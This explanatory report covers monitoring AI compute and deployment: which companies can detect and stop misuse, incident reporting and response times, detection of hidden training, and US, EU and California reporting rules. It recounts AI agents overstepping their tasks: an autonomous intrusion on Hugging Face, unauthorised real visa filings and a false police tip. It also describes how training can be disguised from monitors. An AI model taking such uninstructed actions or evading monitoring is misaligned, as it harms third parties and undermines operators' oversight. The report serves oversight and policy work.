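# Monitoring AI compute and deployment so that misuse can be stopped quickly

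## Who can see misuse of an AI system, and who can stop it

Monitoring AI compute and deployment means tracking who runs powerful AI systems, on whose hardware and for what purpose, so that somebody can notice harmful use and stop it. Three kinds of company do most of this monitoring. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains a model and usually sells access to it. A deployer builds a product on that model, such as a coding assistant or a bank's chatbot. A compute provider, usually a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), owns data centres and rents out the chips inside them. Public authorities own almost none of this infrastructure and depend largely on what the companies tell them.

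Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. Application programming interface (API) access lets a customer's software identify itself with a secret key and send requests to a model that stays on someone else's servers. Open weights are model parameters, the numbers set during training, that a developer publishes so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. An agent is a model with software that lets it act towards a goal, for example by browsing websites, running code or filling in forms.

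### Following one harmful request

In a hypothetical case, a man fired by a shipping firm asks a coding assistant's agent to break into the firm's payroll server. He claims that the firm has ordered a security test.

When a user gives an AI system a false story, only the user knows that it is false. Everyone else has to infer it from indirect evidence, and the name on the account may not help. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys to run a campaign against several victims, so that the requests appeared to come from someone else.

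The deployer, here the company behind the coding assistant, holds the man's account and payment details. If it keeps logs, it also has the conversation and a record of every tool the agent used. It may well not keep them. James Perry, who leads incident response at the security firm CrowdStrike, writes that AI infrastructure is often unlogged in his abstract for a May workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (*Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, 2026). The deployer can suspend the account, take away a tool such as network access, or stop the agent partway through its task. Any of these actions may break something else. Saul (2026), who runs AWS's customer incident response team, advises companies to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking production, and to catalogue the API keys and service accounts that their AI systems use.

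The coding assistant sends the request to the developer, which also receives requests from all its other customers and can therefore compare traffic across products. No single deployer can do this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers of monitoring: automated classifiers screen inputs and outputs, slower classifiers recheck whatever the first ones flag, and further monitors periodically scan the accumulated logs. But the developer may see only the deployer's key, not the man using the assistant. It can refuse the request, or block him if it can tell users apart. It can also revoke the key, but that cuts off every honest user of the coding assistant too.

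A developer can also fail to monitor its own traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an internal setting at Anthropic disabled the biological-weapons filters from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where some 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. The setting also excluded this traffic from every review mechanism, so nobody checked it for misuse during those eleven months. When Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse.

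The compute provider that hosts a developer's AI system knows who its customer is, what it bills them and how heavily they use the machines, but it does not ordinarily read prompts. Under the "shared responsibility" arrangement common in cloud computing, the provider secures the infrastructure and customers secure what they run on it. The provider can stop misuse by suspending a customer, but that could take an entire AI service offline to stop one user.

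Finally, the shipping firm sees strange logins on its payroll server. It doesn't have the prompt or the account name, and it may not know that the intruder is an AI agent. It can protect itself by blocking the connection or unplugging the server, but the agent can still try somewhere else. Something similar happened to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face detected and contained an intrusion by an AI agent, and OpenAI established only afterwards that its own models had carried it out during an internal test, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The break-in was not misuse, because no person had ordered it, but Hugging Face was in the same position as the shipping firm.

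The party best placed to see misuse is seldom the one best placed to stop it. The target of the misuse has the best evidence of harm but can protect only themselves, while the compute provider could stop nearly everything but knows least about the content. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see all the signs of harm, and that detection needs several parties, including the people affected. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure is not specific to misuse, so it is a loose guide at best, but it suggests that a company relying only on its classifiers will miss a good deal. If the person misusing the system runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the deployer, the developer and the compute provider can no longer see or stop the misuse. *Incident Reporting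 Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent incident reporting to cover this gap.

### Misuse and control incidents

The payroll case is an example of misuse, which means that a person or group uses an AI system to cause harm or break the law. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), from the NIST workshop, gives as other examples a criminal who gets a model's help with a bioweapon and a state actor who runs cyber operations through multiple accounts with one AI company. It groups misuse with malfunction because the AI system is the source of the harm in both. Attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data, form a separate category.

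A control incident differs from misuse in that nobody directed the AI to do what it did. The official US definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's term for artificial intelligence since autumn 2026 and implies no particular level of capability.) In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator limits the task or keeps humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so an agent obeying commands that an attacker hid in a web page counts as an attack. A near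 miss is an event that did not become a control incident but foreseeably could have.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026, though nobody had hacked or tricked it.

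Other cases are harder to classify. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to calling the models "rogue" after the Hugging Face intrusion, arguing that they had been given both the task they were pursuing and the access they used. The agencies' definition partly answers this objection, because it depends on whether the operator directed the particular action. OpenAI had asked for a high score on a hacking benchmark, not for a break-in at another company. But the definition also covers breaches of "implicit" policies, which are harder to judge. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly rule out submitting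 forms.

Monitors can often wait to determine whether a person was behind an AI system's actions. Hugging Face had to contain its intruder before anyone knew whether a person had sent it. The same channels serve both cases because the evidence that settles the question (prompts, tool calls, and the key or account in use), the switches that stop the system, and the outsiders who need a warning are the same.

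The operator of a wayward agent can stop it by ending the run, whereas someone who misuses a system can return under a new account. But operators may be more reluctant to disclose an agent's misbehavior than a stranger's crime, because the failure is their own. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents involving its agents only after third parties had made them public, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

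### Sharing, reporting and response

People in the field often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguished between them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a NIST workshop.

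Information sharing is continuous and runs in many directions among companies, researchers and governments, so that they can learn from one another and prevent incidents. In the payroll case, the developer might tell its rivals about the bogus security test so that they can look for the same pretext. Incident reporting happens within a defined window after a qualifying event. It runs one way, typically from a company to an authority, and gives that authority an overview of what is going wrong. Incident response begins as soon as someone has identified the incident, and its purpose is to contain and repair the damage. The company's own teams and the affected parties exchange information during the response. For example, when the deployer suspends the account and the shipping firm unplugs the server, each needs to know what the other has done.

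Warning the victim is hard to place in this scheme. The Forum counts affected parties among the actors in a response, while NIST, NSA and CISA put coordination with them in a "Report" stage, along with notifying the government and informing the public. The Forum's placement seems better, because a regulator that wants an overview can wait a week for an accurate account, but a firm with an intruder on its server needs the warning sooner.

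In the issue brief that accompanies the slides, the Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to act on the report, which is true however much companies must report. The Forum also argues for narrow, precise definitions of what companies must report, with near misses shared voluntarily. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in limiting what is required. Sidhu and colleagues note that others want mandatory reporting of every incident and near miss.

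### Response time as a sum

How quickly misuse ends depends on five steps:

response time = detection + triage + notification + decision + action

Detection is the time from the first harmful action until someone able to respond notices it. Triage is telling a real incident from a false alarm and judging how serious it is. Notification is the time it then takes to tell whoever needs to know. Decision is choosing what to switch off, and action is switching it off.

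Suppose the agent in the payroll case has left a back door in the server, so banning the man's account won't end the intrusion and only the shipping firm can stop it. The developer finds the intrusion in a log review after 120 hours, and its staff take another 10 hours to rule out a genuine security test. Under an imaginary law, they then have 72 hours to warn the firm, and they use all 72. The firm takes 6 hours to decide to shut payroll down and 2 hours to do it. Legislators later cut the deadline for warning the firm to 24 hours.

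| Step | Hours, 72-hour deadline | Hours, 24-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 120 | 120 |
| Triage | 10 | 10 |
| Notification | 72 | 24 |
| Decision | 6 | 6 |
| Action | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 210 | 162 |

The new law cuts the deadline for warnings by two-thirds, which shortens the whole response by 23%. Even if warnings were instant, the response would still take 138 hours. Halving the detection delay under the old deadline would save 60 hours, more than the new law saves.

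The sum assumes that each step waits for the one before, but in real responses steps can overlap. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model to spy on roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a ten-day investigation during which the company banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. Such overlap makes the total time shorter than the sum. And when the developer itself can cut off access, it can do so before it tells anybody, so a reporting deadline doesn't affect how soon the activity stops.

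Still, the few cases with usable dates suggest that detection is the longest part of the delay. An AI model submitted the false police tip, a control incident, on 18 July 2026. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Detection therefore took 72 days, and notification took another 9, which includes any time spent on triage. The police's spam filter had caught the tip before it reached an investigator, but nobody there knew where it came from.

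A similar case involved unauthorised use by people. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The access path stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip in April 2026, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it. Two incidents that a company chose to disclose are weak evidence about other incidents.

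Companies can respond to incidents faster if they prepare. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting severity scores in advance, which speeds up triage. They also recommend writing a policy that fixes the response to defined scenarios and enforcing it automatically, so that most of the decision is made before an emergency. Companies should also build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, the agencies say. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the shutdown policies should cover the failure of a monitor as well as misbehaviour by an agent. The agencies wrote these recommendations mainly for companies that train and test agents, but say deployers may find some of them applicable.

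## What a compute provider can observe

A compute provider runs the building, machines and network that its customers' AI systems depend on. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that this allows the provider to play. As a securer, the provider protects models and data against theft. As a record keeper, it stores information about who used which machines and when. As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether their work matches what they declared. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules.

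Heim and colleagues wrote mainly about the few large companies that train the most advanced models, and they were fairly optimistic about monitoring those customers. Providers already keep many of the necessary records because they use them for billing and fraud detection. They can probably recognise a large training run and estimate how much compute it used. But they can't tell which model a customer is running, or what data went into it, without looking at the customer's code and data. Whether a customer is misusing compute usually depends on those details, so the analysis is much less encouraging about catching criminals than about catching undeclared training runs.

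### Signals that don't require customer data

Providers collect names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses, device identifiers and login times. These records connect a machine to a paying customer, which is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the man in the payroll case rents two chips to run an open-weight model instead of using the coding assistant. No deployer is involved and no developer sees his requests, so the compute provider may be the only company in the chain with a record of him. If the shipping firm finds the rented machine's IP address in its logs, the provider can look up who was renting the machine at the logged time.

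Heim and colleagues expect that customers can fake many of their account details, and point to websites that claim to generate convincing photos of fake IDs with AI. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify who a customer is, make faking harder. But the most thorough checks that Heim and colleagues discuss, such as commissioning intelligence reports on a company's owners, suit a handful of very large customers rather than somebody renting two chips.

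Chip type, chip numbers and hours of use are more reliable, because the provider assigns the hardware itself. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the rental time gives the most compute a customer could have used. This quickly narrows down who could have trained a large model, but it doesn't show what the chips did or whether they sat idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates chip counts as a weak signal for checking treaties, where one operator effectively controls all the jobs in a data centre and can make a big job look small. A customer can also divide work among several providers, so that none sees its full size.

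Power draw shows whether chips are busy and how their activity rises and falls, but it is a poor measure of how much computing they have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy used by one operation depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where it fetches them from and the voltage. Whoever controls the machine can change all of these, and a power meter shows none of them separately. From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the paper calculates how much hidden computation a power reading could not rule out. In the worst case it was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for the declared work, which exceeds one because hidden work can use a faster number format. Under much stricter assumptions, for example that an inspector can rerun the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059, or about 6% of capacity.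 A provider already knows which chips are in use and for how long, so power readings are more useful to it as a clue to the kind of work than as a measure of the amount.

Traffic between chips helps a compute provider identify which machines are working on the same job. Training a large model produces a lot of this traffic because thousands of chips must exchange results at every step. But companies also run inference for large models across several chips, so Scher and Thiergart doubt that traffic inside a single server distinguishes training from inference.

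Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves their networks. A training run exchanges little data with the internet, whereas a model that serves users constantly receives requests and returns answers. Providers can infer little about the content from the volume, which is tiny for text. Ten million tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write) take up roughly 40 megabytes. The destinations may be more useful than the volume for detecting hacking. A rented machine that tries to log in to hundreds of outside servers looks suspicious whether or not it is running an AI model.

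### How training differs from inference

Workload classification means using such signals to work out what kind of job a machine is running. The first task is to separate AI from other work, since the same chips also render video, simulate physics and mine cryptocurrency. The second is to separate training from inference.

Training repeats three operations. The forward pass makes a prediction, the backward pass calculates how each parameter should change to improve that prediction, and the optimizer update makes those changes. Inference needs only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari explain in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. A provider can't look for this ratio directly because it doesn't know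 how many tokens the customer has processed.

Timing is easier to observe. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, then slow down together while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the rate at about one cycle per second, with power falling by about 30% in the slower phase. Inference usually has no such cycle, because the software that serves users keeps adding new requests and removing finished ones.

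*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of how many extra servers a data centre operator could safely connect to the same power supply. The study found room for about 21% more servers when they run inference, but only about 3% more when they run training, because the servers' power use then peaks at the same time.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for regulation as developers spend more compute on inference and as fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, becomes more powerful. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, because the model generates many answers and the software then updates the model's parameters according to how good those answers were.

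### Experiments in classifying workloads

In a 2024 review by Heim and colleagues, the strongest evidence cited was a set of classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with up to 95% accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. The reviewers doubted that this result would carry over to a commercial cloud, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. However, six commercial providers said in interviews for the review that they often collected this kind of machine data already, to improve their services.

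Rahman and Tajdari have since come closest to reproducing the provider's situation. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips routinely produce, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the chip was doing. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate in judging whether a job was training. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

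That false-alarm rate could make most alarms false at a cloud company where few jobs are training. Suppose customers run 10,000 jobs in a day, of which 100 are training. If the same rates applied, the classifier would find 99 of the 100 and also flag 303 other jobs, so about three out of four alarms would be false. The provider could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training jobs. It could also ignore every job below a certain size, as Heim and colleagues suggest, since they were concerned with very large jobs.

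Disguised training is harder to detect. To measure how much harder, Rahman and Tajdari held back one family of disguises at a time, trained the classifier on the others and tested it on the family held back. Average accuracy was 95.2% when the person hiding the training didn't know how the classifier worked, but fell to between 43% and 87% when that person had studied it. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging for detecting large training runs, although the largest machines in the experiment had only eight chips.

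These results also depend on readings that no one has tampered with. On an ordinary cloud server, the provider controls the layer of software underneath the customer's, so the customer can't easily alter the readings. But some customers rent a bare machine and run all of its software, and a regulator may not trust the provider either. In both cases, a sensor outside the chip is safer.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the brief dip in power caused by the optimizer update. They then tried four ways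 of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. The classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time without having been trained on them. It detected the fourth only 48–88% of the time, but adding a rule that checked for the dip raised this to at least 98%.

An inspector can also check whether a chip is running only what the customer declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip doing its declared work, which was inference and idling, and built a monitor that raised an alarm at anything else, without needing examples of forbidden training. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When training alternated with declared inference, the median delay before an alarm was three seconds.

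The weak point is the reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle. That failure is obvious, but if the operator runs training while the inspector is making the reference recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong. A cloud company might also need a new recording each time customers change what they run.

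A single meter for a whole data centre would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether such a meter could detect the one-second rhythm that training produces in power use. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate, but only in simulated data. Large batches of inference can produce a similar rhythm, which the method could mistake for training, and equipment that smooths a data centre's demand to help the electricity grid can flatten the signal.

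None of these experiments took place on a working cloud with thousands of paying customers. They are good evidence that training leaves a recognisable trace, but weaker evidence that a provider could detect it routinely without wrongly accusing many customers.

### Why compute volume reveals so little misuse

Even a perfect classifier would tell the provider only that a customer was training a model or running one, and both are ordinary things to do. The amount of compute doesn't help much either. Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, on 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In practice the chips achieve 40% of that speed, which engineers call 40% utilisation. The run uses

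10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

Now somebody uses the finished model. It has 10¹¹ active parameters, the ones that take part in producing each token, and each of them costs about 2 FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition. Generating a billion tokens, enough to fill several thousand novels, uses

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is about 50,000 times less compute than the training run used. Misuse can take far less still. If the agent in the payroll case processes 10 million tokens while it breaks into the server, it uses a hundredth of the compute needed to generate the billion tokens. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens, perhaps to remove its safeguards, also takes less compute than generating the billion tokens, even though it uses three times as much compute per token as inference.

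| Job | FLOP | Time on all 10,000 chips | Equivalent time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 10²⁵ | 30 days | 820 years |
| Generating a billion tokens | 2 × 10²⁰ | 50 seconds | 6 days |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 15 seconds | 42 hours |
| Payroll break-in, 10 million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁸ | Half a second | 83 minutes |

All the times assume 40% utilisation. Chips that generate text often achieve less, so the workload in the last row might take several hours, but most of the gap would remain.

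The hardware would not attract attention either. If all the model's parameters are active and each takes up two bytes, the model takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two H200 chips. A criminal who rents two chips for an afternoon looks to the provider like a student or a small company doing the same.

If the man uses a developer's service instead, he is even harder to pick out. If the developer generates a trillion tokens a day for all its customers, the break-in would account for one hundred-thousandth of a day's output, and the compute provider would see only the total.

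Compute volume can expose some kinds of misuse. A group that trained a dangerous model from scratch would need a large cluster for weeks, and a thief who ran up an enormous bill on a stolen account would stand out against the account's past use. But most people who misuse a finished model don't need to do either. To find them, the provider has to rely on suspicious connections to outside machines, or on a warning from a victim or a company that can read the prompts.

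### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses hardware to hide a workload from the owner of the machine. The customer's code and data stay inside a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, which even the provider's administrators can't look into. In 2024 Heim and colleagues listed Nvidia's H100 and data-centre processors from AMD and Intel among the chips with this feature, and noted that cloud companies were increasingly offering it.

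Confidential computing usually changes little for the provider, which doesn't look at prompts, model parameters or training data anyway. But providers normally reserve the right to look if the customer agrees, if they need to keep the machines working or if the law compels them, and confidential computing can remove that option. If the police then bring a court order about the man and his two rented chips, the provider can hand over his account details and bills, but not what he typed or what the model answered. Heim and colleagues present this as an advantage, because foreign customers could trust a provider without fearing that its government would demand their data. But investigators lose evidence that they could once have obtained from the provider's machines.

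The provider still assigns the chips, charges for the hours, supplies the electricity and carries the network traffic, so it keeps those signals. It may lose access to readings from inside the chip. Heim and colleagues caution that detailed technical data about a machine can itself reveal something about the customer's data, so a strict design might hide these readings too. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built would then have no input, but an external power meter would still work.

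The same hardware can also give a provider information it couldn't otherwise obtain, because it lets a customer prove one fact about a workload without revealing the rest. A customer could prove, for example, that they ran a particular safety test or did not train on a particular dataset. In principle, a cloud company could rent chips only to customers who prove that they are running a model with its safeguards intact. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use. The methods would also do little to help in the payroll case, because a proof that the right software is running doesn't show whether the user has lied to it about a security test.

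## Reporting large-scale compute use to governments

Governments use compute reports to learn who is using, or is about to use, a large amount of compute. The European Union already requires developers to file them. The United States has proposed several reporting requirements and revoked one. In November 2026, it introduced a narrower control aimed mainly at China.

Suppose a start-up wants to rent 10,000 chips for 30 days for the training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP worked out above. Depending on the law, the compute provider, the developer or the firm that shipped the chips might have to file a report. The reporting requirement can be based on the total compute that goes into one model, on capacity (how much computing per second a customer can use), or on who the customer is.

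The report would typically list the start-up and its owners, the type and number of chips, the data centre, the dates and the stated purpose. Under most US proposals it goes to the Department of Commerce, and in the EU it goes to the European Commission. Officials can then compare the names with sanctions lists, ask questions, require safety tests or, if the law allows it, order the provider to cut off the start-up's access.

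### The banking model

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government adapt its know-your-customer system for banks to companies that rent out AI chips. Under the banking system, US banks must identify their customers, find out who really owns a company, check risky customers more closely and report suspicious activity. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, collects the reports and enforces the rules.

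The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and convert them into FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold of about the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold would prompt the provider to finish its checks, and a customer who reached the threshold without passing them would lose access. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the start-up would set off the warnings on about day 15 and day 24. The provider would usually know sooner, because an order for thousands of chips goes through a sales team.

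The provider would collect each customer's proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors. For key staff and everyone who owns or controls the company, it would also record date of birth, nationality, home address and an identity document number. It would verify these details against government registries and ask what the compute was for. The provider would keep most of this in its own files and report to the government only those customers who matched a high-risk profile, for example because they were on a sanctions list, had funding of unclear origin or wanted far more compute than the most advanced models need.

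Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers responded by splitting their deposits to stay under the $10,000 that banks had to report, which is called structuring. Compute customers could split their use in the same way. A company that used 40% of the threshold at each of five providers would use twice the threshold in total without triggering the 50% warning at any of them. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to compare customer records, perhaps with cryptographic methods that reveal only the names two lists have in common.

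Egan and Heim did not design the scheme to catch most misuse. They left inference aside, and they acknowledged that some models trained with little compute already raise concerns about chemical weapons or help with hacking. They also suggested combining the scheme with light identity checks on all cloud customers, which President Trump, in a January 2021 executive order, had told the Commerce Department to introduce. Those lighter checks could reach the man in the payroll case, who rented two chips.

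### US reporting duties since 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, is the closest the United States has come to a general duty to report compute. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers also had to describe how they protected the model and share their safety test results. Companies had to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which would take about 100,000 of the start-up's chips.

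The Commerce Department proposed two rules to implement the order. The January 2024 proposal would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report within 15 days when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with hacking. The September 2024 proposal would have required developers and cluster owners to report every quarter, including on their plans for the next six months.

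Neither rule was final when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the order that the quarterly reporting rule was meant to carry out, but the rule requiring identity checks on foreign customers still had a legal basis in an order Trump had issued in 2021.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies that could not legally buy the most advanced chips were renting them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the list of top chip importers as data centres there sold computing power to China. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, released a rule to stop this, which took effect three days later. The rule also formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide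 chip licensing system that BIS had never enforced.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company from China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by TechCrunch that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 of the start-up's chips would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than Biden's order did, but only if they have ties to the listed places.

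Suppliers use know-your-customer checks to show that they did not know of a forbidden use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. The rule can also cover chips already in place, because a data centre that later starts selling above-limit access to such a company needs authorisation. Operators that were already selling such access have 90 days to obtain a licence.

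The rule also creates something close to a routine compute report. US companies can receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence if the transaction is included in a monthly report, due on the first working day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. It records transfers of chips, so BIS learns who has them but not what anyone is running on them.

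### Bills on remote access and chip location

The November rule controls the supply and use of chips, not cloud rental itself. In January 2026, BIS still did not consider cloud computing services to be exports (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license remote access directly and penalise violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it also needs the Senate's approval. In late November, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) still described it as passed by the House.

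The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 26 June 2026, is more relevant to misuse. It would let compute providers report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department but would not require them to, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A provider could therefore report a customer for what it appeared to be doing, whatever the size of the order. The bill's sponsors had foreign adversaries in mind rather than ordinary criminals.

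The Chip Security Act, a bill aimed at smuggling, would require the Commerce Department to set up ways of verifying where advanced chips are, and chip makers to report credible signs that chips had gone to forbidden buyers. The bill does not specify a method, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one based on signal travel time. A trusted server at a known place contacts the chip, and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can delay the answer to make a chip look further away, but can't make it look nearer. The method doesn't detect remote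 use, so a chip in Malaysia passes the test even if everyone using it is in China.

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding it to the annual defence bill and also approved the AI Overwatch Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a November draft of the AI Overwatch Act that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on the final text.

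### The EU's notification duty

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model, whoever owns the chips, to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. In its guidance, the Commission tells developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, so it can receive a notification before the model exists. The start-up's run would just qualify, but it would have to be ten times as large to reach the threshold in Biden's order.

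The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", so besides notifying the Commission, its developer must test it, secure it and report serious incidents. The developer can try to show that its model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account what it can do and how many people use it. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026.

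California also has a compute threshold in force, but the law behind it doesn't set up regular reports on compute. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about it and report safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

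### California's proposal on automated AI development

On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom presented recommendations that a state agency had prepared with a panel of four experts. One would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would also let the state cap this practice. To enforce a cap, the state would need something to measure, and it could at least compare compute use with a provider's bills.

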